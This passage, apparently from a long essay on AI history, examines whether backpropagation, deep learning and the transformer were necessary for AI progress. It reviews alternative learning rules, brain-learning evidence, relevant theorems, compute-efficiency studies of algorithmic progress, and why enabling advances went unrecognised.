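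Surprisingly, 30 random directions are of some use even in a space with billions of dimensions, probably because a trained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so many different small changes will bring them out. Backpropagation also has less of an advantage here than in learning from text, because reinforcement learning with backpropagation also relies on random attempts.

None of this shows that AI could have done without backpropagation, because all these models were first trained with it. Evolution strategies can replace it in the last stage of training, but the first stage still depends on it. Ma and colleagues kept backpropagation for the gradient and used random nudges, computed on otherwise idle chips, to estimate how far each weight should move. This cut the time to reach a given loss from 7.5 hours to 3.9.

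### Learning rules modelled on the brain

Other substitutes come from attempts to explain how brains could learn. Neurons don't seem able to carry out backpropagation. In the two-weight example, the backward pass multiplied the output's slope of 2 by *w₂* = 3 to get the hidden unit's slope of 6, so the error travelled back through the same weight that had carried the signal forward. A connection between neurons transmits in only one direction, so a brain would need separate backward connections whose strengths kept matching the forward ones as it learned. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg raised this difficulty, called the weight-transport problem, in 1987.

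In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the strengths need not match. Their method, feedback alignment, gives the backward connections fixed random weights. If the backward weight in the example is 1 instead of 3, the slope for *w₁* comes out as 4 instead of 12, which is too small but still moves *w₁* in the right direction. In larger networks, many of the random weights initially point the wrong way, but the forward weights gradually come to roughly agree with them. Hinton, who had given up for a decade on the idea that the brain uses backpropagation because of the weight-transport problem, called the result a miracle.

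In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the units adjust their activity until the prediction errors are as small as possible. Each weight then changes based only on the activity and error of the two units it connects. Under some conditions, this gives the same gradient as backpropagation.

Hinton's forward-forward method, from 2022, trains a network without a backward pass. The network processes a real example and then a fake one, such as a digit with the wrong label. Each layer changes its own weights so that its units are more active for real examples and less active for fake ones. These changes require no information from later layers.

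*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) collects the strongest published results for each method. The table combines some of these with results from Ma and colleagues' experiment on random directions.

| Method | What guides a weight deep in the network | Demanding test | Result against backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Error sent back through random weights | ImageNet | Much worse |
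| Weight Mirror | Error sent back through weights that learn to match | ImageNet, 50 layers | 23.4% error against 22.9% |
| Predictive coding | Prediction errors in neighbouring layers | Small photographs, about 15 layers | Close |
| Forward-forward | The layer's own activity | ImageNet | 26% correct against 76% |
| Random directions | The final loss alone | Language model, 355 million weights | Loss of 8.5 against below 3.0 |

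The substitutes more similar to backpropagation generally perform better. Weight Mirror, the most similar, nearly matches backpropagation on ImageNet. It also sends detailed errors back from the output, and it solves the weight-transport problem while keeping the rest of the algorithm. Forward-forward differs much more and performs far worse. Predictive coding is in between, and the version that reproduces backpropagation's gradient takes about 100 times as much computation.

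Al Mubasher and Awad also say they would change their minds if a method that sends no error back through the network matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-like language model, with similar computation. They found no such result. This is real evidence that good substitutes are hard to find, but the comparison favors backpropagation because chips and software have developed around the large matrix multiplications it uses, and companies have spent vastly more on it than on all its rivals. Backpropagation itself had no comparable results in the 1980s.

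### If brains use backpropagation

The writer Jacob Lagerros argued in 2018 that the brain could show whether AI still lacks a "secret sauce", an important principle that nobody has discovered. If brains learn by something like backpropagation, evolution and engineers have arrived at the same solution, so deep learning is on the right track and human-level AI might need little more than scale and engineering. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but produced something else, and people still learn from far less data than machines, there is probably a better algorithm to find.

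Lagerros pointed out that the comparison shows nothing if evolution could not have produced backpropagation. Animals lack wheels because a wheel needs an axle separate from the rest of the body, not because wheels are a bad way to travel. Evolution may have missed backpropagation for a similar reason.

Even if brains do use backpropagation, the conclusion is too strong, because a shared algorithm would rule out only one kind of missing ingredient. Learning also depends on what a network starts with, how its parts fit together and what it is trained to predict. Hinton's capsules also used backpropagation, but he thought they contained an idea that ordinary networks lacked. Children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model does, and innate structure might explain this just as well as a different learning rule.

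The researcher John Wentworth replied that the important question is whether brains use gradient descent, not whether they use backpropagation. He observed that a supply chain of competing companies can be viewed as carrying out backpropagation. If bread becomes more valuable, bakeries will pay more for flour, and mills will then pay more for wheat. Each price reflects how much a little more of that good would add to the value of the final product, so prices act as gradients passed back from buyers to suppliers. Backpropagation is not the only way to compute a gradient. Wentworth pointed out that finding one means solving a large set of linear equations. Backpropagation starts with the last equation and works back, while other methods can work on many equations at once. Evolution strategies also follow the gradient without backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues prove that in large networks,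 with small enough mutations, the average step of these strategies approaches the ordinary gradient, so they are a substitute for backpropagation but not for gradient descent.

Neuroscientists have found some evidence that individual neurons receive their own error signals. Valerio Francioni and colleagues at MIT trained mice to rotate a pattern on a screen towards a target using only their brain activity. The researchers chose a handful of neurons whose activity turned the pattern towards the target and another handful whose activity turned it away. Signals in the neurons' outer branches, where feedback from other brain areas arrives, carried information about errors and rewards, and whether these signals were positive or negative depended on which group the neuron was in. Disrupting the signals impaired learning. A single chemical broadcast of "good" or "bad" to the whole brain would not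 produce this pattern, but backpropagation would, as would several alternatives to it.

One of these rivals comes from Yuhang Song and colleagues at Oxford. They argued in 2024 that brains first settle into the activity they should have had and only then change their connections. In their example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day an ear injury stops it hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also be less likely to expect the smell of salmon. In their scheme, other connections change to compensate, so the bear still expects to smell salmon. They found that this scheme fits several experiments on human and animal learning better than backpropagation does.

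How the brain learns bears more directly on whether general intelligence requires backpropagation than on whether AI is nearly complete. People are generally intelligent, so if their brains don't use backpropagation, general intelligence is possible without it, though engineers might still have no practical way to build it that way. If brains do use backpropagation, they are a second example of a working system that relies on it, but other systems might not need it.

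### What theorems can and can't establish

Mathematical proof seems able to test necessity without alternative histories, because a theorem can cover every possible system of some kind. In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70% of the time. For its next 100 pushes, the robot is offered a choice between opening the door at most *k* times and opening it more than *k* times. A competent robot chooses "more than" if *k* is 50 and "at most" if *k* is 90. It switches at about 70, so an observer who sees only the robot's choices can work out how often a push opens the door. Repeating this for every action in every situation gives a complete model.

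The theorem also limits the error. If the true probability is *p*, the goals involve *n* repetitions, and the agent's chance of success is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, the estimate is off by at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 10%, this is about 7 percentage points when *n* = 100 and about 0.7 points when *n* = 10,000. An agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals need not contain a model. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state of an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, which is simpler than real life. In an earlier theorem, Richens and Tom Everitt had shown that an agent that copes well with a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately causal model of it.

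These results support part of what Pearl and Tenenbaum claim, since a sufficiently general agent needs some representation of how the world works. But they show only that an ability is necessary and leave open how to get it. The model could come from a Bayesian network drawn by experts, a transformer trained by backpropagation, or a brain. It may not be a separate part of the system. In principle, an impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem.

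People sometimes make the opposite mistake with another theorem, taking it as proof that neural networks are sufficient for intelligence. In 1989 several mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function, over a limited range of inputs, as closely as one likes. This result, called universal approximation, shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the network will be small enough to build. With the 56-layer network of 2015, for example, training missed weights that would have matched the 20-layer network's performance. Universal approximation also gives no reason to expect AGI from neural networks in particular, since Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have the same property.

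The size problem does give deep learning an argument for having many layers. Two ReLUs can compute a "tent", a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from ½ to 1:

*f*(*x*) = 2 × ReLU(*x*) − 4 × ReLU(*x* − ½)

Feeding the output into another copy of the tent gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and each further copy doubles the number. Twenty layers, with 40 ReLUs in all, produce a zigzag of just over a million straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag takes about a million units. The deep network is much smaller because each layer reuses what the earlier layers computed.

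This is the closest thing to a proof that depth is necessary, but it applies to particular functions, and nobody has shown that intelligence requires such functions. Other systems can also reuse intermediate results, as an ordinary program does when it calls the same subroutine twice. The argument is therefore good evidence that an intelligent system needs many stages of computation that build on one another, but weaker evidence that those stages must be layers of a neural network.

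The most direct way to test whether deep learning is necessary is to see how well a method without layers performs. In 2024 researchers built Infini-gram, which predicts the next token by finding the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in a collection of five trillion tokens, then counting what came next. It uses no neural network and works much like IBM's language models of the 1970s, but with far more data. It predicted the right token 47% of the time. When it generates its own text, however, it soon copies something irrelevant and strays from the topic. Counting is an impressive substitute for deep learning when the text resembles something already written, but it does poorly otherwise.

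### The Median Group's count of insights

In 2018, the Median Group took a statistical approach, compiling a list of the major insights behind current AI and building an interactive model that estimates when the remaining insights will arrive. According to *More Insight Timelines*, the list goes back as far as China's Han dynasty, presumably because a mathematical text from that period explains how to solve systems of linear equations.

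The model assumes that AGI will arrive when researchers have accumulated enough insights. An insight here means a fundamental advance that lets AI do more with the same resources, so extra computing power doesn't count. The user supplies a guess at what share of the necessary insights people have already found. In its simplest form, the calculation is

years left = *K*(1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*)

where *K* is the number of insights so far, *p* the share found and *r* the number that researchers add each year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the list has 150 entries and grows by two a year. If people have found 80% of what AGI needs, about 38 insights remain, and they will take 19 years. If the share is 50%, they will take 75 years, and if it is 95%, only four. The historical list does nothing to narrow down *p*, which is the number that matters most.

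It is also unclear what counts as one insight. "Deep learning" could be one entry or separate entries for ReLUs, dropout, residual connections and better starting weights. Splitting every entry in two would not change the estimated wait, because *K* and *r* would both double, but splitting unevenly would. People know recent research in more detail, so they are likely to divide it more finely than the work of earlier centuries. If 20 of the 150 insights come from the past decade and someone splits each of those into three, the list grows to 190 and the rate triples to six a year. With *p* still at 80%, the estimated wait falls from 19 years to eight.

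Christiano was recalled as saying that superintelligent AI was "plausibly zero or one" nontrivial theoretical insights away, and that there had been no such insights since the 1980s. By that standard, backpropagation might count as an insight, and everything in deep learning since then would be a trick.

The model also treats every insight as necessary, with no substitutes. In 2010, pre-training with stacked Boltzmann machines would have seemed to belong on the list, but it proved replaceable. Linnainmaa, Werbos and Rumelhart each had an insight, but AI needed only one of those insights. The count is also less reliable as a forecast because it leaves out computing power. Many ideas were of little use until computers were fast enough, and more computation can sometimes replace an idea altogether, as it does with LeNet on a modern laptop. *More Insight Timelines* calls for judgements of relative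 importance to go with similar lists. Weights would stop dropout from counting for as much as backpropagation, but someone would first have to work out how much each contributed.

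## Experiments that measure how much each advance contributed

Researchers usually measure an advance's contribution by the computation it saves. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one:

gain = (compute the old method needs) / (compute the new method needs), for the same performance

Suppose an old method takes 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to train a model to a loss of 3.0, and a new one takes 2 × 10¹⁸. The gain is the ratio of the two, 4, which is about how much computing power grows in a year at the current rate. A gain below 1 means the new method is worse. To find the gain from a single component, researchers often retrain the system without it, which is called an ablation.

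### Image recognition after AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much compute image classifiers needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. It made 1/22 as many passes through the training images and used half as many operations on each pass. They estimated that hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same period.

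The figure of 44 is sensitive to how the gain is measured. AlexNet made 90 passes through the images, but its accuracy was almost as high after 62, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the choice of target accuracy matters even more. The compute needed halved about every eight months for a target of 60%, but every three weeks for a target of 88%.

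Hernandez and Brown thought the factor of 44 probably underestimated progress, because it leaves out what AlexNet itself contributed. No previous system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so they had nothing earlier to compare it with. They measured refinements made after deep learning had taken over image recognition, and the gain from deep learning itself could be far larger.

### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

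*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 instead of new training runs. It fitted to these results a version of the scaling law in which each weight and each token of data counts for more every year. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

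Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000. Later papers often quote this number, but Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and said they had not directly observed a gain of even 10,000. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, five gains of 7.2 would give roughly 19,000, so the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total.

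Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a serious problem with this approach. The fit assumes that every company's methods are equally good at any given date, but a company with better methods may choose to use less data. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

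Some evidence suggests that this happened. A reanalysis of the Chinchilla experiments, which kept the methods fixed, put the scaling law's exponent for data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Whitfill therefore first guessed that they had overstated the yearly rate of progress ninefold. Because yearly gains compound, a rate nine times slower would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

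Whitfill doesn't put much weight on this comparison, since the two studies differ in many other ways. The bias could also run in the opposite direction. In a simulation where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 93% if companies with better methods tended to use less data, and 16.5% if they tended to use more. Anson Ho, the lead author of the original estimate, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

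### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200.

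| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its signals | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| How training moves the weights | Plain gradient descent with momentum | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67 |
| How the network represents word order | Fixed wave patterns | Rotary encoding, which reflects the distance between words | 1.44 |
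| The rule each unit applies | GeLU, a smoothed ReLU | SwiGLU, a version with a gate | 1.17 |
| How the network rescales its signals | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, a simpler formula | 1.09 |
| How the step size changes during training | Inverse square-root or linear decay | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is modest, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older positional encoding, activation function, normalization and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. In the full comparison with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

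They compare changing one component of a modern network to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Changing one component of a network may similarly reduce performance by more than that component improved it when it was introduced. This makes it hard to divide the credit for AI among its parts, since the separate contributions add up to more than the whole.

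The combined gains also depend on how one measures them. Gundlach and colleagues used curves fitted to models of many sizes. With individual training runs, the gain would have been a factor of 2.7 over the retro transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. Both are still well below the product of the separate gains.

Even with generous allowances for changes the experiments did not test, such as better training data, the total gain at this scale was a factor of about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

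### Gains that grow with scale

A possible explanation is that the gain isn't a fixed number. Take two imaginary methods, and let *c* be the compute in units of 10¹⁶ operations. Suppose that the avoidable loss, the part that more compute can remove, is 2*c*^(−0.05) for the old method and 2*c*^(−0.10) for the new one:

| Compute used by the old method | Avoidable loss | Compute the new method needs to match it | Gain |
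|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2.52 | 10¹⁵ | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.00 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.59 | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.26 | 10¹⁸ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.80 | 10²⁰ | 10,000 |

Someone who tested both methods at 10¹⁴ operations would reject the new one, and someone who tested them at 10¹⁶ would see no difference. At 10²⁴ the old method is far worse, even though the new method is the same in every row. In general, if the old exponent is *a*, the new one is *b* and the methods are equal at *c* = 1, the gain is *c*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

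Gundlach and colleagues tested whether real methods behave like this by training transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on web text. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On the fitted curves, the transformer's lead grew from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to a factor of 29 at a loss of 4.4. The lead grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in that compute nearly doubles it.

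The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. The refinements made after 2017 therefore seem to help about equally at every size, as does AdamW. The only other change whose benefit was found to depend on scale was Chinchilla's balance of data and model size, which replaced an earlier rule from Kaplan's group that put most extra compute into larger models. Following the earlier rule wastes more compute as models grow.

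Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the earlier balance of data and model size | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains from the two changes that depend on scale multiply to about 1,300. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 88% of the total reconstructed gain (3.12 of 3.53 in base 10), and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. The reconstructed total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, and the difference could come from better data, untested changes or errors in either estimate.

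If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from the growing benefit of a couple of old ones. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give in that time. The rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Some transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token. As such models grow, their gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays twofold if, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, it does not depend on scale.

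### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs, and the largest model had 29 million weights. Ho pointed out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the conclusions about the largest models depend on extrapolating a line across five or more orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in the slope greatly changes the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

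Another weak point is that the experiment used only one LSTM design as its baseline, with a single layer. A two-layer version did worse at every size, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better methods for scaling LSTMs might narrow the gap. However, the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably made the transformers' lead look smaller, because transformers are particularly good at using long texts.

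*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence when it describes the dependence on scale as "conclusively" shown, since the evidence is one set of small experiments. Ho is more cautious. He thinks the results give the idea real support, but he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper and would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute.

The study could also have underestimated the effect. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, two other papers found that the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimated a gain of 7 at 10²² operations, and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰.

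### Other experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed dividing advances into those that help only with a lot of compute and those that help at any scale. They trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million weights for 50,000 steps each, then counted how many steps each modified version needed to match the unmodified one. With layer normalisation, the smaller model needed about 27,200 steps instead of 50,000, a 1.84-fold gain.

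| Change | Expected to depend on scale? | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares some of the lists of numbers used in those comparisons. Both changes harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. They may have helped the larger model, because both modified versions of it reached a lower loss than the unmodified one. By the study's definition, a lower loss should give a gain above 1, so the last two figures in the table look wrong.

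The changes that were supposed to help equally at every scale did not do so either. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. The experiment used only two model sizes and short training runs, so this could be a quirk of the set-up, but it is a reason to doubt that advances divide neatly into two classes.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain in compute efficiency from published translation results. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations had matched the best earlier system, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger transformer had a gain of about 52-fold over a different system. They put the gain at 20- to 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, which is reasonably close given how different the methods are.

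A broader experiment suggests that data contributed a larger share of the progress than any of these studies estimated. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of seven public recipes for building language models and seven public collections of text, dating from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10¹⁹ operations per model and scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data gave a gain of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes gave 3.7.

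Multiplying those two gains predicts a 44-fold improvement. But the newest recipe and the newest data together improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost any data.

Newer designs differ in whether their gain depends on scale, so scale dependence should be tested separately for each advance. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the gain over an ordinary transformer rose with compute and reached 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations for the best variant. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 1.13 to 1.29 for a different design, with no trend across four scales.

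### What a measured gain leaves open

The transformer's gain of 352 shows that it mattered enormously, but not that AI needed it. Taken literally, the gain means that an LSTM could have reached the same loss with 352 times as much compute. At recent growth rates, compute increases that much in a little over four years, or in about 14 years if only the hardware improves. On this evidence, the transformer resembles the draught in Mackie's house fire because it made the result come sooner, though by years instead of minutes.

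The real delay might have been longer, because the gain measures the number of operations, not the time they take, and LSTMs make poor use of GPUs. For example, FlashAttention, which rearranges the calculations in attention to suit a GPU's memory, had a gain of 1.00 in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, but it cut the training time from 484 minutes to 320.

The measure also fails when the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, because the gain is then infinite or undefined. Such a result is the closest these experiments come to evidence that an advance was necessary, but it rules out only the particular method used for comparison.

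A failed ablation can mislead in a similar way. Hernandez and Brown couldn't get ShuffleNet, an efficient image classifier, to learn anything without batch normalisation. They suspected that carefully chosen starting weights would have fixed this, which would mean that batch normalisation was replaceable. Conversely, a component that brings small gains may be necessary for a large model to train at all. Patel and Han think most changes to model design since 2019 contributed mainly in this way, because larger training runs tend to fail in ways that small ones don't.

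None of these experiments measures backpropagation's contribution, because the modern transformers, the retro transformers and the LSTMs all used it, so it cancels out of every ratio. Researchers can't remove backpropagation without replacing it with another training method, and the measured gain depends on which method they choose. The gain would be a factor of about 1.2 million over nudging each weight separately in Gundlach and colleagues' model of 3.6 million weights, but it could be close to 1 over Weight Mirror, which nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet.

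The effect of probabilistic training is even harder to isolate. Every language model in these comparisons learned by lowering the cross-entropy loss, and most of the studies used the same loss to compare models. A model that did not produce probabilities could not be scored this way, however intelligent it was.

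## Why enabling advances were hard to recognise when they appeared

Researchers can measure a compute-equivalent gain only once both the old and new methods work at a useful scale. People deciding what to study or fund in 1970, 1988 or 2005 had no such figures for neural networks, and many of the best informed chose other approaches.

### How long recognition took

The delay between the first statement of an idea and its wide use has varied enormously:

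| Advance | Early statement | Wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian networks | 1921 (Wright) or 1982 (Pearl's algorithm) | Mid-1990s | About 75 or 13 years |
| Backpropagation | 1970 (Linnainmaa) | Late 1980s for neural network researchers, 2012 for AI generally | About 17 or 42 years |
| Networks with several trained layers | 1965 (Ivakhnenko and Lapa) | 2012 | 47 years |
| LSTM | Mid-1990s | About 2015, in speech recognition and translation | About 20 years |
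| Transformer | 2017 | 2019, when Google began using one in its search engine | 2 years |

These figures depend on the dates chosen. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates backpropagation's invention to 1963, which would add seven years to its delay. The transformer's delay was short partly because Google already had the chips, the text and a standard translation test, on which the new design immediately outperformed earlier systems.

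Probabilistic reasoning was in fashion when neural networks were not. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft, recalls a finding by the organisers of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. In 2000, having "neural networks" in a paper's title was associated with rejection, while "Bayesian networks" and "support vector machines" were associated with acceptance. The neural network papers may have been worse, but Bengio remembers prejudice. In Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers, and that reviewers often did.

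In 2007 NIPS rejected a proposed deep learning workshop, so the organisers held their own nearby. By 2011 the blog post *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* remarked that researchers were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural". But early in 2012 LeCun's group withdrew a paper from the main computer vision conference after hostile reviews, even though the paper's convolutional network had set records at labelling the parts of a scene. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition later that year.

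Prizes followed the same order. Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for 2011, and Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won it for 2018. Hinton then shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with the physicist John Hopfield for research from the 1980s. Nobel Prizes often come late, and specialists had honoured Hinton long before this one. Microsoft's *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* lists awards he received in 1992, 1998, 2001 and 2005. His colleagues thought his research was good well before most AI researchers thought it was the way forward. The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to Hassabis and John Jumper for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, only four years after it succeeded. Anyone could compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, whereas the importance of a small network in 1986 was a matter of opinion.

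Papert failed to foresee even the popularity of neural networks. When he attended a meeting late in 1985 to plan a journal issue on AI, he knew that research on them was growing. But he admitted in 1988 that he "would have expressed disbelief" if anyone had said that it would soon be the main topic wherever people discussed AI. He still thought the field was on the wrong track, and attributed its sudden rise to cultural trends.

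He also gave a good reason why early progress in AI is hard to judge. The Wright brothers' first hop was short but plainly a flight, whereas "a little intelligence is counted as stupidity". A network that needs thousands of repetitions to learn a trivial task might be an early advance or a dead end, and its performance on the task doesn't show which.

### Missing computers and data

A good idea that lacks something it needs fails the same way a bad idea does. Hooker calls this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, an 1837 design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough, and others had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

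Convolutional networks at first lacked, among other things, enough training data. LeCun recalls in Deep Dojo that the usual collections of photographs had only a few thousand training examples. A network could memorise them all and then do much worse on new photographs than a program with hand-designed features. A careful researcher who compared the two would have concluded that the network was inferior, which was true for that amount of data.

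Handwritten digits were an exception because the standard collection, MNIST, had 60,000 training images. Simard and colleagues stretched and warped these to make many more. Their convolutional network then misread 0.4% of the test digits, the best result they knew of, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their table. They concluded that getting as large a training set as possible mattered most. So by 2003 there was published evidence that more data would favour convolutional networks, but it came from one fairly easy task.

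Sufficient computing power was also missing. According to Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, the computers used in the 1986 experiments were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. If computing per dollar grew 1.5-fold a year, it improved a further 38,000-fold between those experiments and AlexNet. An advance whose benefit grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to, may even perform worse in a small test than the method it later replaces.

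### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades because an ordinary processor running them spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

Special machines might have helped, but most of those that companies and governments built in the 1980s were suited to logic programs instead. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that a specialised design could be out of date within a generation. GPUs avoided this problem because video game players paid for their development. Hooker notes that a Google network learned to recognise cats in 2012 using 16,000 processor cores, and that a year later other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

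Software matters in a similar way. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, which make logical rules easy to write and neural networks awkward to implement. This gave expert systems an advantage over neural networks before anyone compared their results.

Capsule networks, which Hinton proposed as a successor to convolutional networks, may also have been held back by hardware. Their operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and similar chips. According to Hooker, a new chip takes two to three years and typically $30 million to $80 million to develop, so no company will make one for an unproven idea. It is therefore unclear whether caps networks were a bad idea or just didn't suit the available chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, for which companies now optimise their chips. Text diffusion models,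 which start from noise and refine a whole passage at once, might be better but lack efficient hardware.

Hooker's term "lottery" makes the outcome sound more random than it was. Neural network researchers argued in the early 1980s that they would need machines doing many things in parallel. Around 2005, making single processors much faster became impractical, and chipmakers turned to parallel designs for reasons unrelated to AI. A method that could use thousands of simple processors at once was therefore likely to benefit eventually, though nobody could have known that games would bring this about when they did. Hooker concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened with different hardware. Researchers also have some influence over the odds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for types of hardware that are not yet widely available, which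 would also give manufacturers a reason to build them.

### Discoveries in other fields

Linnainmaa published the general form of backpropagation in research on rounding errors, where people who wanted to train neural networks had no reason to look. Such cases are common enough to have a name, "sleeping beauties", meaning papers that hardly anyone cites for years until citations suddenly rise sharply.

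Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched for them among 22.4 million papers from more than a century of research. They gave each paper a "beauty coefficient":

*B* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and *ℓₜ* is the height in that year of a straight line on a graph of citations against time. The line runs from the paper's first year to its most-cited year, and the sum covers the years in between. Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next. The line rises by two a year, so *B* = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the wait is 20 years, *B* is 190. If citations had grown steadily along the line, *B* would be 0.

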